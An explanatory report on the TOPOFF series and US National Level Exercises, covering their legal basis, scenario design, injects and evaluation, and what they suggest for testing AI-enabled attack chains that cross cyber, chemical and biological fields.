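# TOPOFF and the US National Level Exercises as Models for Testing AI-Enabled Attacks

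## What the national exercises are and why they matter for AI

TOPOFF, short for Top Officials, was a series of four large exercises that ran from 2000 to 2007. In each, federal, state and local agencies in the United States responded to simulated terrorist attacks with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The National Level Exercises continued the series and added earthquakes, hurricanes, an improvised nuclear device and attacks on computer networks. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that coordinates federal help after disasters, organises them on behalf of the whole government. The latest began in April 2026 and will run into 2027.

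The national exercises are a long record of attempts to rehearse emergencies that cut across fields, agencies and levels of government. They matter for AI, though they weren't designed with it in mind, because people who test AI systems have only begun to work on the same problem.

### Types of exercise

FEMA's training page *Exercise Descriptions* sorts exercises into two types: discussion-based exercises, in which people talk through what they would do, and operations-based exercises, in which they do at least some of it.

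The simplest discussion-based exercise is the seminar, where presenters explain existing plans, legal powers and procedures to people who will need them. In a workshop, participants produce something together, such as an operating procedure or an agreement between neighbouring counties to lend each other crews. A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion of a simulated emergency. In a basic one, the scenario stays fixed while the players work through a list of problems. In a more advanced one, the facilitator hands out messages that change the situation, and the players' decisions affect what happens next. FEMA also classes games as discussion-based exercises. A game usually has two or more teams, often in competition, and its designers can either script the consequences of each move or work them out during play.

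The simplest operations-based exercise is the drill, in which a single organisation practises a single function, such as an evacuation. In a functional exercise, command centres do their real work in real time, but the movement of people and equipment is usually simulated. Staff called controllers guide the exercise using a Master Scenario Events List, a chronological list of the messages and events that the players will receive. In a full-scale exercise, crews and equipment go to the scene and act as if the incident had happened, with many agencies and jurisdictions working at the same time. Full-scale exercises cost the most to run, and the organisers have to monitor participants' safety as well as their performance.

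The types of exercise differ mostly in what can go wrong. At a tabletop, a health official can say that the state would ask Washington for antibiotics, and the discussion moves on. In a functional exercise, somebody has to send the request, and the office that receives it may already have hundreds of others. In a full-scale exercise, a lorry has to arrive at the right building with somebody there to unload it. Even experienced people can easily overlook problems of capacity and timing in a discussion, so these problems tend to show up only in functional and full-scale exercises.

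A single national exercise normally combines several types of exercise. The 2011 one, on a catastrophic earthquake, began with a seminar on plans in September 2010. A four-day workshop followed, in which eight states compared the resources they had with those they would need. DHS Office of Inspector General's *National Level Exercise 2011* (2011), a review by the department's internal auditors, reports that an April 2011 tabletop planned for about 30 people drew close to 350, and that more than 4,000 federal employees took part in a four-day functional exercise in May. Different types of exercise also overlapped, with local crews practising search and rescue and the medical response to a school collapse while the command centres worked on simulated damage. Later that year, participants held more seminars and tabletops to work on recovery.

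"National Level Exercise" can mean either the whole cycle, which lasts a year or two, or the big event near its end. Under the 2008 federal plan, that event could be functional, full-scale or a mixture. The parts of the cycle share a common method, the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), which gives planners at every level of government the same vocabulary and the same steps for designing and evaluating an exercise.

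### The legal mandate

American agencies already ran many exercises before TOPOFF. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, counted 201 federal counterterrorism exercises between June 1995 and June 1998, and its *Combating Terrorism* reports that more than half were field exercises, with crews and equipment deployed. Some exercises had a basis in law. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026) explains that President Reagan's 1988 executive order told FEMA to coordinate exercises for national security emergencies but did not require any of national scope. A 1996 act required five years of annual exercises on chemical and biological weapons.

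Senior officials were mostly absent, however. In 1998 the Senate Committee on Appropriations complained that "few of the top officials of agencies have ever fully participated." In a report accompanying a spending bill, it told the government to hold an exercise in fiscal year 1999 with all the key personnel who would manage the consequences of a real attack. *Homeland Emergency Preparedness and the National Exercise Program* (Petersen, Lindsay and colleagues, 2008) traces the idea of a truly national exercise to this instruction. The Department of Justice led the resulting exercise in May 2000, more than seven months after fiscal year 1999 had ended.

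Responsibility then moved to the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in 2002. The second TOPOFF was already in its final planning stages when the department opened, so Justice and FEMA sponsored it jointly in May 2003. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Efforts To Address Lessons Learned in the Aftermath of Top Officials* (2009), the third exercise, in April 2005, was the first for which the department had full responsibility.

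Official accounts disagree about what the law required of the series at this stage. The DHS Office of Inspector General wrote in 2011 that the Homeland Security Act of 2002 had formalised TOPOFF and required a continuous cycle ending in a national exercise every two years. The Congressional Research Service reads the same act as only assigning responsibility for exercises, without specifying their quantity, quality or scope. The second reading fits better with President Bush's order of December 2003, in which he directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to draw up a multi-year exercise plan but did not set how often national exercises should take place.

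Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, after three TOPOFF exercises, and a Senate inquiry found the government badly unprepared. Congress responded by passing the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006, which is still the main legal basis for the exercises. The provision, now in the U.S. Code's section on *Training and exercises*, says FEMA's Administrator must hold national exercises "not less than biennially". These test whether governments can detect, disrupt and prevent catastrophic terrorism, especially attacks with weapons of mass destruction, and whether they can respond to and recover from catastrophes in a coordinated way. The law's focus had also shifted from top federal officials in 1998 to every level of government.

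The same section sets rules for the wider national exercise programme. Exercises must be as realistic as practicable and must stress the preparedness system. Where practicable, they should simulate the partial or complete loss of a state, local or tribal government. Participants should get as little notice as safety allows. Amendments in 2007 added that the design should lead promptly to after-action reports, which record what happened and what should change. In 2019 Congress added the words "and emerging" to the requirement that scenarios rest on credible threats. A planner could cite those words to justify an exercise about an AI-assisted attack that has no close precedent.

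The exercises have been renamed more often than their mandate has changed. A White House programme set up in 2006 and 2007 ranked federal exercises in four tiers, with government-wide exercises directed by the White House at the top. In 2009, the TOPOFF series became the Tier 1 National Level Exercises. After President Obama issued a new preparedness directive in 2011, the name became Capstone Exercise, to show that the event was the high point of a longer cycle of smaller exercises. FEMA returned to the name National Level Exercise in 2018. The exercises took place every year from 2009 to 2012, and then every two years under a revised programme.

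### The exercises from 2000 to 2026

For the years up to 2012, the table takes its dates and places from the DHS Office of Inspector General's October 2011 list, and the exact days of the four TOPOFF exercises from Petersen and colleagues. From 2014 it follows the Congressional Research Service. The inspector general's list has no entry for 2008 and omits the simulated plague in Chicago that formed half of the second TOPOFF and that the same office had described in 2009. Because the list predates the 2012 exercise, it shows that exercise only as a projection. The exercise did take place, and the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on the 2012 National Level Exercise* (2012) records that President Obama took part and held a Cabinet meeting on the decisions that a serious cyber incident would force on the government.

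A radiological dispersal device, which appears twice below, is a "dirty bomb": it scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

| Exercise | Date | Place | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPOFF 2000 | 17–24 May 2000 | Denver, Colorado; Portsmouth, New Hampshire | Pneumonic plague in Denver, mustard gas in Portsmouth |
| TOPOFF 2 | 12–16 May 2003 | Seattle, Washington; Chicago, Illinois | Radiological dispersal device in Seattle, pneumonic plague in Chicago, and a cyber-attack |
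| TOPOFF 3 | 4–8 April 2005 | Union and Middlesex counties, New Jersey; New London, Connecticut; parallel play in the UK and Canada | Pneumonic plague in New Jersey, mustard gas in New London |
| TOPOFF 4 | 15–19 October 2007 | Portland, Oregon; Phoenix, Arizona; Guam | Coordinated attacks with radiological dispersal devices |
| NLE 2009 | July 2009 | Southwestern states | Prevention of terrorism and protection against it |
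| NLE 2010 | May 2010 | Indianapolis, Indiana | Improvised nuclear device |
| NLE 2011 | 16–19 May 2011 | Eight states along the Mississippi valley | Earthquakes in the New Madrid and Wabash Valley seismic zones |
| NLE 2012 | 2012 (planned for April–July) | Washington, DC | Cyber incident with physical effects on critical infrastructure |
| Capstone 2014 | 2014 | Pacific Northwest | Earthquake and tsunami |
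| Capstone 2016 | 2016 | No single place | Five exercises on international threats that called for a response at home |
| NLE 2018 | 2018 | Mid-Atlantic states | Major hurricane |
| NLE 2020 | 2020 | No single place | Complex cyber-attack; FEMA cancelled most of it because of COVID-19 |
| NLE 2022 | 2022 | Pacific Northwest | Cascadia earthquake with aftershocks, tsunamis and a large oil spill |
| NLE 2024 | 2024 | Hawaii; Guam | Large hurricane in Hawaii, with cyber-attacks in Guam |
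| NLE 2026 | April 2026 to 2027 | Colorado and FEMA's Region 8 | Cyber-attacks, with the help of a transnational terrorist group, damage critical infrastructure |

The Congressional Research Service describes the exercises as alternating between adversaries and natural disasters. Recent exercises fit that pattern only loosely, since 2022 and 2024 both featured natural disasters. FEMA does not choose the subject itself. Priorities set by the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the president's cabinet-level forum on security, often guide the design, so the subjects partly reflect what worried successive administrations. Weapons of mass destruction were the dominant subject until 2010. Cyber-attacks appear as a side event in 2003, as the main subject in 2012, 2020 and 2026, and as a complication of a hurricane in 2024.

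Outsiders can learn much less about how the later exercises went. The Congressional Research Service says that reports on their results are not public, though FEMA has released at least an executive summary for one of them, the *NLE 2022 After-Action Report Executive Summary*.

### Harm chains, capability tests and uplift

AI developers and the public institutes that examine their models worry that an AI system could help someone carry out the kind of attack these exercises simulate. They mostly test for this risk separately in biology, chemistry and hacking. This is practical because each field needs its own experts to write and grade the questions, but an attacker could combine several fields.

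An AI-enabled harm chain is a sequence of steps that crosses such fields and leads to serious harm, with AI helping in one or more of the steps. For example, a group that wants to poison people in a city might break into a company's computers, use what it finds there to obtain a toxic material, release the material, and then disrupt hospitals' computer systems as patients arrive. An AI system might help with the break-ins, the material, or the overall plan.

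A capability test measures what an AI system, or a person using it, can do towards a harmful step. Some give questions or tasks to the model alone. Others compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools. These measure uplift, which is how much more likely someone is to complete a step with AI than without it.

A hypothetical example shows why the whole chain matters. Suppose an attack has three necessary steps, and a group without AI has a 50% chance of completing each one, provided it has completed the one before. Its chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, the chance of completing all three rises to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. AI makes success 1.4 times as likely at each step but about 2.7 times as likely for the whole chain, and testing a single step would measure only the smaller increase.

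The same arithmetic can also be reassuring. If one step has only a 1% chance of success even with the best AI help, the whole chain's chance cannot exceed 1%, however much the other steps improve, so testing that step alone provides most of the information needed. This holds only if attackers cannot bypass the hard step, for instance by stealing what they cannot make. A test confined to one field is likely to miss a bypass that runs through another.

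The harm from a completed attack chain also depends on the people who respond to it. National exercises test their response, while capability tests examine what the attacker can do.

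## Simultaneous attacks and linked attacks

Most of the national exercises contained several events, often in different fields, such as a bomb in one city, an epidemic in another and hackers in the background. Such an exercise crosses domains because doctors, police and network engineers all have work to do, but its events need not depend on one another, and in the TOPOFF exercises they mostly didn't.

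### Four ways to combine events

The loosest combination is a set of separate attacks by one adversary in different places. For example, a group might release a disease in one city and a chemical weapon in another on the same day. The attacks share a perpetrator and a date, but neither affects how the other unfolds.

Attacks can also create competing demands for a scarce resource. If both cities need the same specialist team or stock of antibiotics, one has to wait. This can happen even when the attacks are far apart, as long as the responders draw on the same supply.

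A weakening event makes the response to another event worse. For example, if hackers damage a city's telephone network a week before a bomb explodes there, the explosion is no larger, but ambulances take longer to arrive and more of the injured die.

In a harm chain, one step produces something that the next step needs. For example, hackers might break into a chemical plant's network, take over the controls and use them to release a toxic gas. If they never get into the network, they can't release the gas that way.

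A quick way to tell how two events are related is to ask what would happen to the later one if the police stopped the earlier one. A separate attack would go ahead unchanged. A competing attack, or one that follows a weakening event, would also go ahead, but the response would be better. The later step of a chain would fail unless the attackers had another route to it. A single plot can mix these relations. In the earlier example of a group that poisons people in a city, the steps from the break-in to the release form a chain. The attack on the hospitals' computers at the end is a weakening event, because the poisoning has already happened.

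The difference affects how risk is calculated. The expected harm from an event is its probability multiplied by the harm it does if it happens. Suppose a bombing has a 20% chance of succeeding, and would kill 100 people with the telephones working and 150 without. Its expected toll is 20 deaths with telephones (0.2 × 100) and 30 without (0.2 × 150), so protecting the telephone network saves 10 lives on average. Now suppose a gas release would kill 100 people, and has a 20% chance of succeeding if hackers control the plant but no chance otherwise. Keeping the hackers out cuts the expected toll from 20 deaths to zero. An AI system that made the hackers more capable would raise the expected toll in both cases, by increasing the harm from the bombing and the probability of the gas release.

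The table sorts the exercises that clearly combined several events.

| Exercise | Relation between the events | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| TOPOFF 2000 | Separate | Plague in Denver and mustard gas in Portsmouth did not affect each other |
| TOPOFF 2 | Mostly separate, with one weakening event | The Seattle bomb and the Chicago plague were independent, but a cyber event had damaged communications before the bomb |
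| TOPOFF 3 | Mostly separate | Plague struck New Jersey; mustard gas and an explosion struck New London |
| TOPOFF 4 | Separate, probably competing | Dirty bombs in three places would call for the same radiation specialists |
| NLE 2012 and NLE 2020 | Chain | Cyber-attacks caused damage to infrastructure |
| Capstone 2016 | Separate | The event consisted of five discrete exercises |
| NLE 2022 | Chain, but with no attacker | An earthquake led to tsunamis and an oil spill |
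| NLE 2024 | Weakening event | Cyber-attacks in Guam worsened supply problems after a hurricane in Hawaii |
| NLE 2026 | Chain | Cyber-attacks cause damage to infrastructure |

### Why TOPOFF attacked several places at once

The organisers of TOPOFF 2 presented its attacks as one campaign. According to the official summary, *Top Officials (TOPOFF) Exercise Series* (2003), a fictitious foreign terrorist organisation set off the radiological device in Seattle, released plague at several places around Chicago, and made credible threats against other locations. The summary calls these "integrated terrorist threats and acts", but they were linked only by a common attacker, so a doctor in Chicago could have treated plague patients all week without needing to know about Seattle.

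The word "linked" had much the same meaning in TOPOFF 3. Britain and Canada ran their own exercises, Atlantic Blue and Triple Play, at the same time, and one objective was to test how agencies in the three countries passed on urgent intelligence about the incidents. A shared adversary connects separate attacks for investigators, since a clue in London might help the police in New Jersey. But the mustard gas in Connecticut would have made little difference to a nurse handing out antibiotics in New Jersey.

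Planners seem to have wanted separate sites because these put more strain on the bodies that coordinate the response. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of the Top Officials 3 Exercise* (2005) explains that the organisers designed the exercise to evaluate decisions by top officials facing "geographically dispersed" attacks. Susan May, who was a planner in Washington State's health department, writes in *TOPOFF Exercise Offers Lessons for Preparedness* (2003) that the organisers of TOPOFF 2 designed its events to overwhelm local, state and federal agencies. Neither account explicitly gives this strain as the reason for choosing two regions, but it fits both. After a single attack, even a severe one, federal officials can concentrate on one governor and one set of local agencies, whereas after two attacks the same few people in the capital have to follow both and decide how to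 divide resources between them.

Another, more mundane reason was that the planners needed something to happen in each host state. The department invited every state and territory to apply to host an exercise and chose two states for each cycle. For TOPOFF 3, eight states and one territory applied, and the Secretary of Homeland Security picked Connecticut and New Jersey in March 2004, while a working group was still drafting the scenario.

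The load did expose problems with threat levels and coordination. Early in TOPOFF 2, Seattle and the surrounding King County raised their own terrorism threat levels, and officials elsewhere became unsure which level applied to them. The Secretary then raised selected areas, and later the whole country, to the highest level. The organisers repeated a complaint from TOPOFF 2000 that the number of command centres, liaison officers and response teams had complicated coordination, and added that TOPOFF 2 may have had even more. They also suggested that DHS consider staffing at least one more federal support team in case two emergencies happened at once.

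Using different weapons in the two cities showed that the law treated the attacks differently. Washington State received a presidential declaration of a major disaster. Illinois asked for one but received only a declaration of emergency, because the Stafford Act, the main federal law on disaster aid, does not specifically mention biological disasters. Illinois officials worried that this would make some aid to individuals unavailable. The Secretary of Health and Human Services separately declared a public health emergency, and it was then unclear whether that department or Homeland Security had the authority to send certain supplies and teams. Two exercises a year apart could also have uncovered the gap in the Stafford Act, but it was obvious when the two states received different declarations in the same week.

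Around Seattle, the events came closer to competing with each other. On 13 May a bomb exploded south of Tacoma on a bus where terrorists were holding hostages, and on 14 May there were reports of a hostile takeover of a state ferry. The state agencies involved were already dealing with a radiological attack. May reports that some of her department's staff ignored the 12-hour limit on shifts and worked for all 36 hours of the response. She attributes the staff shortage to procedures that sent people to many emergency centres, and doesn't blame the number of attacks.

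The exercises probably understated the competition for resources, for two reasons. First, plague takes days to cause symptoms. When TOPOFF 2 ended, much less than half of the infected population had become visible to the medical system, so demand for beds and staff never peaked. Second, participants in TOPOFF 3 told the DHS Office of Inspector General that large federal teams had arrived unrealistically early. The joint offices from which federal and state officials manage a disaster would not really have opened until six or seven days into the incident. If help reaches both states immediately, officials don't have to decide which state should wait.

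### The cyber event before the Seattle bomb

TOPOFF 2 also included a weakening event. When the full-scale exercise began on 12 May, participants learned that a cyber event the week before had affected the states' communication infrastructure. They then received the report of the explosion in Seattle. The hackers made it harder for others to respond, but did not help the bombers make or place the device. The exercise was an early attempt to combine a cyber-attack with a weapon of mass destruction.

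There is little evidence that it changed much. May calls it a complicating factor, but none of the lessons she drew from the exercise concerns it. She attributes the communication failures to other causes: most emergency crews, local politicians and health workers were unfamiliar with radiation terminology, and the rules did not make clear who should talk to the medical staff treating the victims. Her account reflects the view of one state department, and engineers may have seen more effects.

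Meanwhile, communications broke down in Illinois, though hackers did not cause it. The 64 hospitals taking part relied heavily on telephones and faxes. At one or more locations, the volume of calls overwhelmed the telephone system, and three amateur radio operators had to keep people in contact. A fax to many recipients could take two hours to go through. Staff copied information by hand onto forms and faxed them to a collection point, where others tallied the figures by hand on another form before entering them into a computer.

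So the unscripted failure is better documented than the one the planners wrote into the scenario. A weakening event tests the players only if it takes something away from them. If the organisers announce that the network is damaged but let everyone keep telephoning, they learn how people react to the news, and not how they manage without a network. I would therefore not read the difference in documentation as showing that cyber-attacks matter less than busy telephones.

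### The National Planning Scenarios

By the time of TOPOFF 3, planners could draw on a standard set of 15 National Planning Scenarios, each covering one hazard. The Homeland Security Council, a White House body that advised the president, had produced them with DHS, other federal agencies, and state and local organisations. The table groups the scenarios by field and keeps their official numbers.

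| Field | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | 1: improvised nuclear device of 10 kilotons; 11: radiological dispersal devices |
| Biological | 2: anthrax released into the air; 3: pandemic influenza; 4: plague; 13: contaminated food; 14: foot and mouth disease |
| Chemical | 5: blister agent; 6: toxic industrial chemicals; 7: nerve agent; 8: explosion of a chlorine tank |
| Explosive | 12: improvised explosive devices |
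| Natural disaster | 9: major earthquake; 10: major hurricane |
| Cyber | 15: cyber-attack |

The government meant the scenarios to be a basis for national preparedness standards, against which it could measure each place's capabilities. Treating one hazard at a time makes sense for that purpose. A state can work out whether it has enough antibiotics for a plague outbreak and compare its answer with another state's. If the scenario also contained a flood and a power cut, a poor result would be much harder to interpret.

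TOPOFF 3 combined elements of National Planning Scenarios 4, 5 and 12. It simulated a plague attack in New Jersey and an attack with mustard gas (a blister agent) and a high-yield explosive in New London, Connecticut. Crews in New London practised rescuing, sorting and treating victims, decontamination, and recovering devices. These tasks would have interfered with one another, since a crew that has to check for contamination takes longer to reach people injured in a blast. A discussion of either hazard alone might miss this interaction. But the plague was in a different state, and the attackers did not need it to carry out the New London attack.

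Planners can combine such scenarios into a chain, but they have to write the link themselves. Suppose they combine number 15, the cyber-attack, with number 6, toxic industrial chemicals. If the two run side by side, the network specialists deal with an intrusion, the fire service deals with a spill, and the exercise contains two separate events. To make a chain, the planners have to add that the hackers released the chemical through the plant's control system. They also have to decide what happens if the network specialists shut the hackers out in time. They can cancel the release, which leaves the fire service with no spill to deal with, or let it go ahead, in which case the specialists' success does not affect the outcome.

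TOPOFF 3 had a version of this problem. Intelligence agencies and the police began playing against a fictional terrorist group on 4 March 2005, a month before the simulated attacks. The organisers wanted to test whether these players could detect and disrupt the plot early, but deliberately played down prevention so that the agencies could use their full procedures and supply information to the other players in April. This is understandable, as crews in two states were preparing to respond to an attack, but it made the exercise better suited to testing how agencies follow a plot than how they disrupt one.

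Choosing which chains to write is also harder than choosing hazards. Fifteen scenarios make 105 possible pairs, or 210 if the order matters. Order does matter in a chain, because a cyber-attack that causes a chemical release needs a different response from a chemical release that forces engineers to abandon a network. With a national exercise every two years, planners could never test them all. But many pairs make no sense and a few are obviously worrying, so planners can use judgement to cut the number a great deal.

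Combining scenarios can still reveal links that the planners did not write, as happened with the Illinois telephones. Those links all arise on the responders' side, where real people using real equipment run out of something. Whoever plays the attackers has to supply any links on the attackers' side. If the planners have not thought of a route from one field to another, the responders will not find it by responding well to the attacks in both.

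### The 2024 and 2026 exercises

According to FEMA's *National Level Exercise 2024*, the hurricane in the exercise damaged Honolulu Harbor, the damage caused supply problems, and cyber-attacks in Guam complicated them. The hurricane did not cause the cyber-attacks, but they weakened the response to it. They may also have created competition for ships or supplies, if Guam needed some that Hawaii was waiting for.

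FEMA evaluated the exercise against four national objectives: the implications of climate change for national security, information sharing, response and stabilisation, and longer-term recovery. None of these is specifically about the cyber-attacks or how events in the two places affected each other. Teams also set narrower objectives for each activity, which FEMA's evaluators planned to match to the national ones. An effect that began in one activity and caused damage in another might be recorded under information sharing or not at all.

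Exercises that start with a cyber-attack and trace its physical effects come closer to a harm chain. FEMA's *National Level Exercise 2020* describes a scenario in which widespread cyber-attacks significantly affected critical infrastructure and "community lifelines", FEMA's term for services such as energy, water and medical care. State and regional players were to come from New England, Arizona, California and Nevada, but FEMA cancelled most of the exercise.

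National Level Exercise 2026 takes up a similar idea. According to the Congressional Research Service's July 2026 update, its scenario involves cyber-attacks that damage critical infrastructure and are facilitated by a transnational terrorist organisation. The objectives include sharing information, keeping track of the situation, managing resources during cyber incidents, and testing messages to the public. The players include federal agencies, FEMA's Region 8, which covers Colorado and five other states, and Colorado itself, where TOPOFF 2000 simulated a plague outbreak in Denver. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned electricity companies, is also taking part, so the scenario probably includes power cuts.

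The scenario of the 2026 exercise is a chain, since there would be no damage without the cyber-attacks, but it is a short one for the attackers. They have to get into the networks and do harm there, and the harm then spreads without further effort from them because services depend on one another. In the chains that worry people who test AI systems, the attackers have to succeed several times, in different fields, and each success requires its own skill. The exercise also focuses on coordinating consequence management, so most of the play is likely to concern what happens after the last point at which anyone could have stopped the attack.

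The Congressional Research Service does not mention AI in its account of the exercise. The scenario could easily include it, with an AI system providing part of the terrorist group's help to the hackers, but there is no public sign that the planners have written it that way. Other exercises this summer did include AI. The National Guard's Cyber Shield, held in Arkansas in July, centred on a simulated attack on electrical power infrastructure and incorporated AI and drones, according to Major Cibeles Ramírez-Rodríguez (2026) in *Cyber Shield 2026 validates Guard cyber readiness for critical infrastructure defense*. She describes AI as one of the technologies shaping intelligence work and network defence, but does not make clear whether the simulated attackers used it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, reported that members of Congress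 discussed simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure in a war game about Taiwan the same month.

Much of the surrounding system still handles one field at a time. FEMA's *2023–2026 Principals’ Exercise Priorities* lists the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure and public health emergencies as separate priorities. A separate law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §665h*, sets up a National Cyber Exercise Program whose exercises must simulate, as far as practicable, the partial or complete incapacitation of a government or infrastructure network after a cyber incident. This requirement covers only one link, from the incident to the failed network. Planners may also consider what happens to a hospital that depends on the network, but they are not required to under that clause.

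Erik Hooks, a former deputy administrator of FEMA, thinks the problem extends to the response itself. In HSToday's *Bridging the Cyber Physical Divide*, he argues that decades of work have produced effective methods for responding to natural disasters, but that existing plans and legal powers do not fully fit a cascade of failures that starts with a cyber incident. The declarations in TOPOFF 2 are a modest precedent for his concern, since the law at the time did not fit a biological attack well.

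The Department of Energy and the Department of Health and Human Services also run their own major exercises, on energy security and medical preparedness respectively, with other federal agencies, states and private companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that neither department has to coordinate these with the National Level Exercise, and that there may be no one who combines the results. A cyber-attack that cuts power to hospitals would be relevant to all three exercise programs.

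## How a scenario is written and run

Planners who want one event in an exercise to lead to another have to write the connection before the players arrive, usually long before. TOPOFF 3, the April 2005 exercise that simulated plague in New Jersey and mustard gas in Connecticut, is a good case to follow from start to finish because government inspectors attended many of the planning meetings as well as the exercise.

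### From objectives to a scenario

The Office of State and Local Government Coordination and Preparedness, a part of DHS, ran TOPOFF 3. Its officials told the DHS Office of Inspector General that they had started planning about 70 days after TOPOFF 2 ended. They spent the second half of 2003 going through the lessons of earlier exercises and asking agencies what they wanted to practise. The exercise had four objectives:

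- **Incident management:** test the full range of existing procedures for handling a terrorist attack with weapons of mass destruction.
- **Intelligence and investigation:** test how urgent intelligence moved between agencies in the United States, Britain and Canada.
- **Public information:** practise coordinating what the three governments told the media.
- **Evaluation:** identify lessons and promote good practice.

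None of these objectives specifies a particular weapon. Under FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), planners still settle the scope and objectives before they choose a scenario. Otherwise they risk writing an exciting scenario and then looking for something it might test.

The TOPOFF 3 objectives were probably too broad to help the writers much, because almost any event can be justified as a test of all existing procedures. In FEMA's example of a good objective, the staff of an imaginary Central City issue a public alert within 15 minutes of hearing about a hazardous material spill. From that objective, a writer knows that the exercise needs a spill, a call to report it and a way to time the alert.

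Between November 2003 and June 2004, the preparedness office and its contractor formed five working groups. The Scenario Working Group assessed threats, invented the enemy and drafted the story, with help from professional writers, research assistants and subject experts. The Intelligence Working Group planned what analysts would receive before and during the attack, and in what order. The other three dealt with control and evaluation, public affairs, and the role of companies.

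All five groups took part in planning sessions in the host states and in three large conferences, in June 2004, November 2004 and March 2005. The last conference ended on 3 March and intelligence analysts began playing the next day, leaving no time for big changes. Some agencies decided on their roles only a few months before the exercise, and FEMA's planners did not take an active part until October 2004. The writers presumably had to fit these latecomers into an existing story.

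*Project Highlight*, an account of public-affairs support for the Department of Health and Human Services, describes a scenario in which attackers released mustard gas on a crowd in New London and then set off a vehicle bomb among the people already affected. The plague in the scenario also spread to Canada, which gave Canadian and American officials a reason to talk to each other and so served the objectives on intelligence and public information.

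### Injects, controllers and a television network

The Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) sets out the scenario as a timetable. In TOPOFF 3, the preparedness office kept control of the list, set fixed deadlines for it and assigned it to a dedicated team.

The Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Volume V* (2005), a manual on terrorism prevention exercises, sets out what an entry contains. For example, a controller might telephone the state health department, speaking as a doctor at a hospital that isn't taking part, and report four patients with severe pneumonia. The entry gives the time of the call in the story and in real life, which can differ if the organisers have compressed events. It summarises the event and names the controller, the intended player and the means of delivery. It also gives the expected action, such as the health department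 asking for samples and alerting other hospitals, and has a notes section for recording what actually happened.

The expected action is a prediction of what competent players will do, and players don't always do it. FEMA therefore has planners prepare contingency injects, which the manager of the list releases if needed. If the health department does nothing about the four patients, a second hospital might ring to report six more. Riecker writes from experience in *Build a Smart Exercise and Respond to the Unexpected* that organisers often improvise these injects to steer players back. He has also recruited chief executives, including some nobody expected to take part, to ring players and prod them. Such prompts keep the exercise going but make its results harder to interpret, because a department that acts after the third prompt might not have acted at all in a real emergency.

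Many controllers work in a simulation cell, a room from which they phone and write to the players on behalf of every organisation not taking part. The same few people may answer for a dozen agencies in a morning without the players noticing.

For TOPOFF 3, a contractor also created the Virtual News Network, which broadcast for four to eight hours a day on closed-circuit television and had a secure website. Its staff reported events in all the participating countries as they happened, and the organisers used its broadcasts to deliver injects. Real news organisations could not obtain the footage.

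Television is a useful way to deliver injects because everyone sees the same report at the same moment, whether or not it is correct. A spokesman interviewed on air has to say something before all the facts are in. Many participants told the inspectors that the network was realistic and educational. It was realistic for 2005, but a single broadcaster that the organisers control could hardly reproduce an emergency in which thousands of people post conflicting accounts and some of the recordings are fake.

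### The Universal Adversary

The Scenario Working Group wrote unusually detailed dossiers for the Universal Adversary, a fictional terrorist network that closely imitated real ones. The dossiers included names, photographs and drivers' licence numbers. Analysts who receive names, photographs and travel records can do their ordinary work of checking whether two people have met or whether one person is using two names, whereas they can only pass on a report that "a terrorist cell is planning an attack".

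By December 2005 the Department of Homeland Security had made the Universal Adversary a standard tool. Planners could choose among five kinds of opponent: the violent fringe of the anti-globalisation movement, domestic right-wing extremists, environmental and animal-rights extremists, global jihadists, and lone actors or small groups. They then wrote a seven-stage timeline of the plot, from the event that provokes the group to the group's own review after the attack. They recorded these facts in a document called the ground truth. During play, an adviser checked every unscripted inject against it to prevent contradictions, such as two controllers putting the same suspect in two cities on the same day.

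Planners could also agree to add irrelevant material, which the manual calls "white noise". Without it, analysts can assume that every report matters, which makes their task much easier than a real investigation.

In the month before TOPOFF 3's simulated attacks, analysts received message traffic and intelligence reports, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) passed information to state and local agencies by telephone or secure fax. The DHS Office of Inspector General calls this the first intelligence play before an exercise in the series. But a summary of TOPOFF 2, reposted by the online archive The Black Vault, mentions "significant pre-exercise intelligence play" in 2003. TOPOFF 3's play may have been new in its length and in the detail of its dossiers.

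Because the organisers had deliberately played down prevention, the attacks would happen on schedule whatever the analysts found. Even so, senior planners said that intelligence agencies had identified "preventable acts" during the 30 days. This is encouraging but weak evidence. The inspectors asked to attend an Intelligence Working Group meeting but received an unclassified briefing instead, and they also failed to get into the debriefings afterwards. Their report does not say what the acts were, how many there were, or whether the agencies could have stopped them in time.

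The planners could have learned more without cancelling the attacks. The 2005 manual describes an attack tree, a diagram of every step and choice open to the attackers. Planners mark the path they expect the attackers to take, and later the path the attackers and players actually took. Where the two differ, the players may have forced the attackers to change course. Even when the attacks must go ahead, an evaluator could record that on, say, 20 March the analysts identified a suspect whose arrest would have ended the plot. The evaluator would count this as a success, and the responders would carry on as planned. For a harm chain, such a record would show where the chain would have broken.

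### Thirteen thousand injects

National Level Exercise 2011, which simulated an earthquake in the central United States, shows how long an events list can become. The DHS Office of Inspector General reports that controllers supplied about 13,000 injects over four days, while officials worked in 12-hour shifts around the clock. That is an average of more than two injects a minute. Planners can't give much thought to each of 13,000 messages, so most must have been routine requests and damage reports whose main effect was to create a workload.

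Tornadoes and floods had struck much of the region in the preceding weeks, and four of the eight states and one FEMA region had to drop out. Controllers used some of the injects to simulate them. A simulated state makes only the requests in its script, and is late or confused only if a writer has made it so. The organisers therefore partly chose the load on the federal offices.

FEMA Administrator Craig Fugate wanted the exercise to "break the system". According to FEMA, earlier exercises had stopped at the "breaking point". A FEMA official explained that breaking the system meant pushing it until participants could see where it failed. Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano set the related objective of finding the point at which the government had sent out everything it had and many needs were still unmet.

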